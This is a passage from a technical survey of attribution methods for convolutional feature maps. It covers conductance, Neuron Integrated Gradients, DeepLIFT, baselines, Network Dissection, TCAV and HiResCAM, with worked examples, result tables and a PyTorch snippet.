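∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂F/∂a_j) · (∂a_j/∂x_i).

Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients splits each pixel's score into one part per unit. Collecting the parts that belong to unit j gives its conductance:

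Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_j) · (∂a_j/∂x_i) dα.

The conductance of a feature map is the sum of the conductances at its positions. Summing over all the units in a layer recovers the pixel scores, so conductance is also complete, meaning that the conductances in any layer the whole computation passes through add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Dhamdhere and colleagues use tiny networks to show how other scores go wrong. In the saturation example, the hidden unit is y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1). (The paper prints max, but only min produces the saturation it describes.) The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At x = 1, the hidden unit's gradient × activation is 0, while its conductance is 1.

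Gradient × activation can also overshoot. Suppose the hidden unit is y = x and the output is max(y − 1, 0). At x = 1.1 the output and the conductance are both 0.1, but gradient × activation is 1.1, eleven times too much, because it applies the slope of 1 to the whole path from zero. The printed example uses an input just below 1, where the gradient is zero and gradient × activation correctly gives zero. The sign can also be wrong. If the output is 2·max(y − 1, 0) − y, raising x from 0 to 1.1 changes the output from 0 to −0.9, but gradient × activation is +1.1.

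Dhamdhere and colleagues give a simpler example in which internal influence has the wrong sign. The hidden unit is y = −x and the output is y, so moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1. The conductance is −1, which matches this change, but the internal influence is +1 because raising y would raise the output. Feature maps can't be negative after a ReLU, but the signs also disagree when a map is less active on the picture than on the baseline.

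Leino and colleagues reply that this criticism assumes a measure of influence must satisfy completeness, which they see no reason to require. They also note that only one of two established power indices in game theory satisfies it, and that the appropriate index depends on how independent the participants are. They are right that +1 is the correct measure of sensitivity, but the slope alone isn't enough to measure contribution. In the three-map example, averaging the gradient along the path from zero gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.75, which ties A3 with A1 although A1 contributes twice as much.

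### One hundred photographs and a correlation of 0.92

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an ImageNet-trained Inception network with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance for the predicted class's logit. They removed each filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, so that its ReLU always gave zero, and correlated the scores with the fall in the logit. They did the same with three other scores. They also compared the scores with ablation on 100 inputs to a network that classifies text as positive or negative.

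| Score | Correlation with ablation, photographs | Correlation with ablation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The older score, gradient × activation, takes less computation and did better both times. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient, which makes ablation "artifactually similar" to gradient × activation.

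The reason is only partly good. Gradient × activation is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a single map, so the two are certainly related. But anyone who wants to know that effect should still prefer the score with 0.92, because it estimates the effect closely. The objection works if the question is how much a map contributes, since single removals can mislead when other maps may compensate. In that case, though, the 0.79 and 0.88 that Dhamdhere and colleagues cite in favor of conductance are weak evidence too.

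The choice of filters is a better reason for caution about the photograph results. If each score was tested on its own top ten filters, as the description suggests, a saturated filter like A1 would never have entered the test of gradient × activation, because its score would be near zero. The correlation of 0.92 would then show only that the filters gradient × activation ranks highly matter about as much as it predicts, not whether it misses other important filters. The paper mentions no such selection for the text network, where the correlation was even higher, but that network has only a small layer between its pooled filters and the output, so saturation may have been rare. Molchanov and colleagues' comparison with 4,224 removals covered every map, but it used the training loss.

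Dhamdhere and colleagues tested internal influence without its main advantage. They averaged its gradients along the path from a black image, whereas the work on class experts used real pictures of a class.

In a second test on the photographs, they removed filters cumulatively in order of conductance until the network changed its prediction, which took 3.7 filters on average. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than 10, and none needed more than 16. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. Conductance evidently finds filters that the prediction depends on, but the paper gives no corresponding figure for gradient × activation, which is the more important comparison.

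### Choosing filters for a new classifier

For the feature-selection test, Dhamdhere and colleagues picked four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five kinds of water vessel, and averaged each score over 30 images per class. Instead of ablating filters, they kept the ones with the highest averages, trained a simple linear classifier on those alone, and tested it on about 20 further images per class. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all four sets. Guessing would give 20%.

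| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

Conductance led at every size, though its margin over gradient × activation shrank from 12 points to 3. The one exception was the water vessels with 15 filters, where internal influence was slightly ahead.

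This is an advantage for someone who wants a few filters that characterize a class. It doesn't show which score better explains the original network, because the new classifier learns its own weights. A filter that the original network hardly uses can still help the new classifier if it carries a lot of information about the class.

### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

Dhamdhere and colleagues stopped at 100 photographs because their TensorFlow implementation of conductance, which added extra gradient operations, scaled badly. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) prove that conductance can be computed without the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel, which the formula seems to require.

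Write x_i(α) for the value of pixel i at point α of the path. Since the path is straight, x_i − x′_i is the rate at which the pixel changes, dx_i/dα. Moving the sum over pixels inside the integral gives

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_j) · [ Σ_i (∂a_j/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dα) ] dα.

By the chain rule, the bracket is just da_j/dα, the rate at which the hidden unit changes as the picture fades in. So

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_j) · (da_j/dα) dα.

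The pixels have dropped out. Conductance is the path integral of the gradient at the hidden layer, along whatever curve the activations trace while the image moves in a straight line. With n steps, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k-th image on the path, it becomes

Cond_j ≈ Σ_{k=1}^{n} ∂F/∂a_j (x⁽ᵏ⁾) · [a_j(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − a_j(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)].

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje call this version Neuron Integrated Gradients. It requires only the activations and the gradient of the output with respect to them, both of which the VGG-16 program from the section on hooks already captures. The following code reuses that program's `model`, `layer`, `keep` and `stored`. The variable `black` holds a black picture preprocessed the same way as `image`.

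```python
n = 50
scores = torch.zeros(512)
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(keep)
for k in range(n + 1):
    y = model(black + (k / n) * (image - black))[0, 281]
    A = stored["A"]
    if k == 0:
        y_black = y.item()
    else:
        (grad,) = torch.autograd.grad(y, A)
        scores += (grad * (A - previous)).sum(dim=(2, 3))[0].detach()
    previous = A.detach()
handle.remove()
gap = (y.item() - y_black) - scores.sum().item()
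```

If `gap` is large compared with the change in the logit, the path needs more steps. The `LayerConductance` class in Captum does the same job.

Computing conductance with fifty steps takes at least as much compute as fifty forward passes. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this is more than ten times the compute needed to ablate all 512 maps, so conductance makes sense there only if the goal is to measure each map's contribution. For all 4,224 maps of the network, conductance still takes much less compute than ablation.

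The curve through the hidden layer can double back, so a map's conductance can differ from the effect of any kind of removal. Suppose a map detects faint edges. Its activation rises from 0 to 2 while the picture is dim and falls back to 0 as the picture brightens. If the gradient is 1 on the way up and 0.5 on the way down, the conductance is 2 − 1 = 1. But the map's activation is 0 on the actual picture, so removing the map there changes nothing.

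*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that such paths also undermine a theoretical claim. Sundararajan and colleagues had used a theorem about sharing costs to argue that only path methods satisfy completeness and a few other natural axioms. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that shares are never negative. Neither condition holds for neural networks, and a path that doubles back gives a counterexample to the claim as stated. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom that no input may get a negative score if moving any input from its baseline toward its actual value never lowers the output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class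 of methods. These results do not show that conductance is the only correct score for a feature map, and Dhamdhere and colleagues never claimed that it was.

Conductance found useful maps in an early convolutional layer of a deeper network, ResNet-152. Lundstrom and colleagues ranked the layer's units by average conductance over the training images. Zeroing the highest-ranked units first quickly ruined the network's accuracy, while zeroing the lowest-ranked first generally did less damage than zeroing units at random. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. They compared the ranking only with random order, so the test doesn't show whether integration was worth the extra computation.

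They also restricted the sum over pixels to one region, which ranks units by how much they contribute to that region's attribution. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they chose the right-hand light and removed the top 1% of units in a convolutional layer. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the pixel attributions moved to the left-hand light.

### MNIST and DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared the scores on a small network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. In each of its two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them all to those values. The error is the difference between the actual change in the top class's logit, measured relative to the average logit, and the change the scores predicted.

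| Score | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The score in the first row multiplies the gradient at the actual image by the difference between the activations on that image and on the black image. Integration did no better than this one-step score, and if anything slightly worse. It took 564 seconds with 10 steps, compared with 14 seconds for the one-step score, though better batching would have narrowed the difference. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn against generalizing from the similar results, because the one-step score remains vulnerable to saturation.

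The biases likely explain this, perhaps because they were too small to matter in this digit network. In a ReLU network with no biases, halving the brightness of an image halves every activation and leaves the same ReLUs switched on. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from black, and one step gives the exact integral. Saturation like that in the three-map example needs a constant, such as the 3 in min(s1, 3). The output was also a difference of logits, which avoids the flattening that softmax adds.

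DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in 2017, handles saturation without a path. It runs the network on the actual input and on a reference, then makes one backward pass. In that pass, its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with a ratio of differences. In the three-map example, the cap is 3 − ReLU(3 − s1). As s1 goes from 0 to 4, the input to the ReLU falls from 3 to −1 and its output falls from 3 to 0, a ratio of 0.75. Multiplying this ratio by the change of 4 in s1 gives A1 its score of 3. In fully connected layers, DeepLIFT by default uses a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately. This probably explains why the default did so much better when many units changed at once.

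However, DeepLIFT can score two networks differently even if they compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two such networks, which both output 1 for the inputs 3 and 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network, and 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both. When DeepLIFT is used to rank maps, the scores can therefore depend on how the layers after the maps are written. Whether this is worse than integrated gradients' larger error against ablation depends on the use. On the small network tested here, DeepLIFT was both faster and more accurate.

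### Which baseline?

All these scores measure contributions to the difference F(x) − F(x′), so the ranking depends on the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero, and they suggest a black image for object recognition.

A black baseline can give misleading scores to maps that detect dark areas. Suppose one such map helps the network recognize blackbirds, and its activation is 5 on the black image and 3 on a photograph of a blackbird. If its gradient is 1 throughout, its conductance is 3 − 5 = −2, which looks like evidence against the blackbird, even though setting the map to zero would lower the blackbird score by 3. Sturmfels and colleagues describe the same problem for pixels, where any pixel that matches the baseline's color gets a score of zero even if it belongs to the object.

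A black image also differs from a set of all-zero maps, because biases can make a network produce active maps from a black image. Suppose that in the three-map example A2 already sums to 3 on the black image, and the other two maps sum to 0. Conductance then gives A1, A2 and A3 scores of 3, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5 instead of 6.5, and A2 drops from second place to last. Cui and Fan argue that the hidden baseline should always be A′ = h(x′), the maps that a chosen baseline image produces, because there may be no image that produces all-zero maps. This rule is sound for explanations about images, but zero maps are the more direct reference when the question is what happens if a filter finds nothing.

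Cui and Fan reject the requirement that the baseline's output be near zero. A network that draws boxes around objects outputs coordinates even for a black image, so attributions should explain how the output differs from those coordinates. They also propose replacing removal tests with a check of how closely the attributions add up to that difference. This checks the numerical integration but not whether the total is divided correctly among the feature maps. For example, swapping the scores of A1 and A3 would make the ranking wrong but keep the total at 6.5.

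Averaging over many baselines avoids relying on a single one. Expected gradients, a method that Sturmfels and colleagues discuss in detail, draws baselines from the training images, and its scores add up to the output minus the average output over those images. This privileges no single color, but the sum converges more slowly. Each path also still passes through blends of two photographs, which are unlike anything in the training data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the early part of a path from zero has the same defect, because the network is extrapolating there and training doesn't constrain its gradients. *FRInGe* (2026) lists several other ways to average, construct or weight baselines, and researchers are still looking for a good default.

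The choice of baseline has changed results in practice. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied Neuron Integrated Gradients to a language model that judges whether a passage answers a search query. They tried several baselines and chose to replace every word with a padding symbol. This left 21% of the model's preference for relevant passages, whereas replacing the words with zero vectors left 67%. Removing the 1% of units that scored highest for "not relevant" then cut a standard measure of search quality roughly in half, while random removals changed it by less than 1%. Their conclusions held with zero vectors as the baseline, but the largest effects of removal were smaller and the important units lay in different layers.

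The layer methods in Captum's *Layer Attribution* use a baseline of zeros if the user doesn't supply one. For an image network whose preprocessing subtracts the average color, a tensor of zeros is a uniform gray-brown picture rather than a black one.

An ablation test also has a baseline, which should match the one used to compute the scores. When Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images, scores computed from a blurred baseline did especially well if the pixels were removed by blurring. A ranking of maps that integrates gradients from zero should be tested with zero ablation, and one that integrates from average activations should be tested with mean ablation. Otherwise, the ranking and the test may disagree because of their different baselines rather than the gradients.

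## 2017 to 2020: what a highly ranked feature map detects

Every score described so far produces a ranked list of map numbers. Knowing that map 150 ranks first for "airfield" explains little without knowing what map 150 responds to, which the gradient doesn't show. From 2017 to 2020, researchers developed several ways to determine what a map detects. They also argued about whether single maps, which many of them call "units", are the right things to interpret.

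### Photographs and synthetic images

The simplest way to find out what a map detects is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the map most. If they all show wheels, the map probably detects wheels, though it might detect roads instead, since photographs of wheels usually show roads too.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, make synthetic images to separate what causes a map to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. They start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction of the gradient of the map's activation, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. This method uses the gradient of the map's activation with respect to the image, whereas a ranking uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the map, so the two cover different parts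 of the network.

Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces noisy patterns that activate the map strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers suppress these patterns by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step, or allowing only images that a second model scores as realistic. Stronger constraints produce more natural images but make it harder to tell whether a detail comes from the network or the constraint.

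A single synthetic image can also mislead. For one map in GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that pushed them to differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the map were consistent with this, and included a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. Photographs alone may be a better guide than synthetic images, since a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues, quoted in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), found synthetic images significantly less informative than natural ones about what activates a network.

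### Network Dissection

Both methods leave it to a person to name the pattern. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automate this step with Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each map k, they choose a threshold T_k that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection:

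P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

They enlarge the map to the size of the image x and mark the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the set of pixels labeled with concept c, the overlap score is the intersection over union,

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Each map gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and it counts as a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

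A score of 0.04 is easy to reach when the mask and the concept cover the same number of pixels, because only about 8% of the mask has to fall on the concept. But a map can hardly score higher on a common concept, because the mask is so small. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, a map whose mask falls entirely on the concept scores 0.05. The score therefore depends on how much area a concept usually takes up as well as on how well the map detects it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks they compare.

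Human raters checked the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognize places. In the last convolutional layer, they confirmed a human-written description for 194 of the 256 maps. For those 194, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human-written ones in a second round. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for simple patterns. The method can't find a concept that is missing from Broden.

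In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether individual maps are special by applying a random rotation Q to the 256 maps of the last layer, so that each new map was a weighted sum of the old ones. The network computes the same outputs as before if the next layer undoes the rotation, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The maps that training produced evidently detect many more concepts than arbitrary mixtures of them do.

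The rotation also affects gradient rankings. It changes the activations A to QA and the gradient ∇ to Q∇. Gradient × activation keeps the same total over the layer, since (Q∇)·(QA) = ∇·A, but the rotation divides that total differently among the maps. A network with identical behavior could therefore have a completely different ranking. The rotation experiment is a good reason to rank the network's own maps rather than mixtures of them.

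### Pictures next to the scores

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combine attribution with synthetic images. They estimate each map's effect on a class by multiplying its activation by the gradient, and call this channel attribution. They display a synthetic image for each of the highest-scoring maps instead of listing the maps' numbers. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, one of these images shows floppy ears. Pointing at an image highlights where in the photograph its map is active and lists the classes the map supports. Clicking on the image shows which maps in earlier layers contributed most to that map.

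A Grad-CAM heatmap might show that the side of the dog's head mattered. This display also shows that the network detected a floppy ear there, and it lets the user compare the maps that favor one class with those that favor another.

The article describes the scores as a linear approximation, chosen for simplicity, and says that for attribution in general "there doesn't seem to be a clear right answer". The output may depend on interactions between maps, in which case the credit for each map depends on the path from the baseline. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues think attribution is well founded between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear. Over longer distances, attribution to high-level features is, in their experience, much more consistent than attribution to the input.

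But consistency doesn't prevent errors caused by saturation. In the three-map example, this display would leave out A1, and vivid pictures of the other two maps could make the omission harder to notice.

The article also warns against replacing the pictures with words. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear maps that seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them, and giving them all the same label would hide these differences.

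### Are maps with a clear meaning more important?

A map with a clear picture seems more likely to matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this idea. They measured how strongly each unit favors a single class with the selectivity index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded the effect on the test loss.

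In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective maps was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand a network through its highly selective units may be misleading. They acknowledged that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features such as fur or wheels.

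Zhou and colleagues removed the bed and waterfall filters described earlier as part of a reply, in which they argue that severe damage to a few of the 365 classes hardly changes overall accuracy. In their AlexNet, too, removing the more selective filters reduced overall accuracy less, but it did more damage to the worst-affected class.

The largest of 365 accuracy drops can be large by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared the filters with random directions. They rotated the layer, as in Network Dissection, and removed one mixed direction at a time. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a filter. They also removed filters one after another, each time choosing the one that hurt a given class most. On average, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing filters at random had a negligible effect.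 These two figures are probably somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues seem to have chosen the filters on the same images they used to measure the drops.

Differences between the networks may explain part of the dispute. Morcos and colleagues generally used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, whereas the basic AlexNet had none. When Zhou and colleagues added it, removing a single filter reduced accuracy on particular classes by less. Network Dissection also found far fewer detectors in networks with batch normalization. In such networks, any single map is probably less important to a class and less likely to detect a recognizable concept.

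### The twenty maps behind "ski resort"

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) chose maps using one set of images and tested them on another. They used a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of places and removed each of the 512 maps in its last convolutional layer, one at a time. For each class, they ranked the maps by how much each removal lowered accuracy on training images. They then removed groups of maps, without retraining, and measured accuracy on new images. They measured accuracy for a single class with a balanced test of telling that class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%.

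| Maps removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

According to an updated version of Network Dissection, the four most important maps detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important maps reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

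The result for the 492 maps is less surprising than it looks because, when a picture doesn't show a ski resort, the single-class test requires the network only to recognize that, not to identify what the picture does show. With 20 maps left, the network could hardly identify what pictures showed, and its accuracy was 2.1%. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a few maps can account for most of what a layer contributes to one class. It doesn't show that a gradient ranking would find the right 20, since the experiment ranked maps by the effect of removing them.

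The study also helps explain why class selectivity was a poor guide. Maps important to many classes matched concepts more closely than maps important to one class or none. A map that detects trees has a clear meaning but is active for forests, parks and ski resorts, so its class selectivity is low.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that all such experiments remove units from a trained network, and so can't show whether it needed to learn selective units. They trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the result as showing that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it can even make them worse. This matters for a general theory of how networks work, but someone explaining a particular prediction still needs to know which maps the trained network uses,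 even if a different network could work without them.

For that purpose, the dispute favors ranking maps separately for each class.

### Maps with several meanings

A feature map can detect different things in different images, contrary to the assumption behind pairing maps with pictures. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that map 55 in one of GoogLeNet's later layers responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rule out a subtle common feature because the synthetic images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They call such units polysemantic.

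Polysemantic units seem to be common. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each unit's activations into ranges, from weak to strong, and labels each range. About 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts, and the rest responded to related concepts in every range. The 85% includes units whose concept changes only when they are weakly active, so a smaller share may have a mixture of concepts in the images that activate them most.

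*Zoom In* suggests that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many units, presumably to fit in more features than it has units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that this makes features interfere with one another, because each feature can have its own direction at right angles to all the others only if there are no more features than units.

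Suppose map 55 ranks first for "cab" on a photograph of a taxi, and setting the map to zero lowers the logit by exactly the predicted amount. The map is responding to the front of the car, but the photographs that activate it most are mainly of cat faces. Someone who looks them up would wrongly conclude that the network recognizes taxis by something catlike, and might start searching the training data for cats in taxis. The error comes from labeling the map using other images, not from the ranking.

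Ablation can't reveal this mistake, because setting the map to zero removes all its meanings at once. Checking where the map is active in the taxi photograph helps, as does looking at other taxis that activate it. Averaging scores over a class doesn't solve the problem, because the same map could rank highly for both "cab" and "tabby cat" for different reasons.

Automatic labels can hide the fact that a feature map responds to several concepts. Network Dissection keeps only the best-matching concept, even if a map passes the threshold for several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) instead combines concepts with logical operators such as AND and OR, which reveals units that respond, for example, to both mountains and highways.

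Polysemantic units also complicate attribution between layers. *Zoom In* points out that a single connection between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships. Later methods, such as *DUNE* (2026), try to split these units into parts with one meaning each.

### TCAV: starting from a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, choose a concept, such as stripes, and measure how sensitive a class score is to it, rather than ranking maps first and then working out what they detect. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), doesn't require any single map to represent the concept.

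The user first collects images that show the concept and a set of random images, and runs both through the network up to some layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction, with length 1, at right angles to the boundary between the sets, and it points toward the concept. For an image x of class c, the sensitivity to the concept is

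S(x) = ∇z_c(A) · v,

where A is the layer's activations on x and z_c is the logit. This is the usual output-to-activation gradient, projected on the concept's direction. It gives the rate at which the logit changes if all the activations move slightly toward the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive:

TCAV = (number of images of class c with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class c).

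In the three-map example, with the three sums as the activations, the gradient is (0, 0.5, 0.75). If images of stripes activate the first two maps and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then S = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. All of S comes from A2 because A1 is saturated. If only A1 detected stripes, S would be zero on this image, and the image would not count toward the score even though removing A1 lowers the logit most. A learned direction would also have small weights on the other maps, which would then determine the sign of S.

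The score counts only signs, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A concept scores 1 if it raises the zebra logit on every zebra photograph, whether very slightly or a lot. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that accounts for size.

### The significance test and the choice of examples

Even a random set of images produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues train the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against different random images. They use a two-sided t-test to determine whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction that halves the significance threshold because they count two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but did not pass the test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important for zebras.

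With 500 runs, even a weak result can pass a significance test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their mean is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so a mean of 0.55 is more than five standard errors from 0.5.

The test also can't correct for a poor choice of concept images, since these stay the same in every run. If all the pictures of stripes show animals, the direction will consistently represent animals in part. The learned directions do pick up such associations. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits.

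The direction found for a concept depends on the comparison images. Kim and colleagues often replace the random images with examples of related concepts, such as dots and meshes when the concept is stripes. The resulting direction represents what distinguishes stripes from other textures, whereas a comparison with random photographs might mainly capture what distinguishes textures from scenes.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that as more random images are added, the score's variance often falls at first and then levels off. This is probably because the score counts signs, and some images of the class have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction flips its sign.

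### Captions, cabs and cucumbers

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. Each network saw a different share of wrong captions during training. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network relied on the image itself. All four relied mainly on the image to recognize cabs. For cucumbers, the networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the image. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely.

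Fifty people tried to answer the same question from pixel heatmaps for two of the networks. They correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These results are a good reason to test named concepts, although the experiment covers only a few small, artificial tasks in which the experimenters knew which two concepts to test.

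In ordinary use, nobody supplies a list of concepts to test for. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to show that GoogLeNet's score for "apron" was sensitive to a "female" concept, but only because they thought to test for it. A ranking of feature maps can reveal something nobody thought to test for, even if it is hard to name.

The TCAV score also depends on the layer, as any ranking of maps does. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the score for the same concept and class can be inconsistent across layers, with examples from ImageNet classes such as "car wheel", "dock" and "lionfish". A score from a single layer is therefore weak evidence about the network as a whole.

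## 2017 to 2025: errors from averaging and saturation, and the repairs

Pairing a map with a picture of what it detects doesn't help if the ranking picked the wrong map. Grad-CAM has two sources of error. It takes the gradient at a single point, so it misses saturated maps like A1, and it averages the gradients over all of a map's positions. From 2017 to 2025 researchers proposed many replacements for its weights, most of which repair only one of these errors.

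### A map whose average gradient is zero

Suppose a map has the activations A = [3, 1; 0, 0], and the rest of the network computes

y = a11 − a12 = 3 − 1 = 2.

The gradient is [1, −1; 0, 0], and its mean is 0. Grad-CAM therefore gives the map a weight of zero, which ranks it as irrelevant and removes it from the heatmap. Yet setting the map to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0. Saturation does not cause this error, since y is linear and the gradient is right at every position. Multiplying the map by the gradient at each position and summing gives 3·1 + 1·(−1) = 2, the same as the drop in score.

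The size of the averaging error has a simple form. Write g_k(i, j) for the gradient ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) and α_k for its mean over the Z positions of map k. Then

Σ A_k·g_k − α_k·Σ A_k = Z · Cov(A_k, g_k),

where the covariance runs over the map's positions. Averaging gives a map too little credit if it is most active where the gradient is highest, and too much if it is most active where the gradient is lowest. If the gradient is the same everywhere, the error is zero. This is the case in the last convolutional layer of networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNets and DenseNets. The problem concerns networks like VGG-16 and AlexNet, and earlier layers in general.

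Averaging can also give credit to positions that don't affect the output. If y were a11 alone, the map above would have a weight of 0.25, and the heatmap would show some brightness at a12. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes this as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that an input with no effect on the output get no credit.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

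The obvious repair is to skip the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compute the heatmap as

H(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j) · g_k(i, j).

For the map above, the products are [3, −1; 0, 0], so the heatmap correctly separates the position that raises the score from the one that lowers it. Summing the products over the positions of one map, instead of over maps, gives that map's gradient × activation score. HiResCAM therefore changes the heatmap. It also changes the ranking for someone who sorted maps by Grad-CAM weights, but not for someone who already ranked them by gradient × activation.

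Draelos and Carin prove that the heatmap is faithful for the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. In such a network, the score is y = Σ w·A + b, so the gradient at each activation A is its weight w. The heatmap's values before any ReLU are therefore the products w·A, which add up to y − b. For the same reason, gradient × activation equals the ablation effect for every map in that layer. The proof doesn't cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient method with a class-specific guarantee for arbitrary networks.

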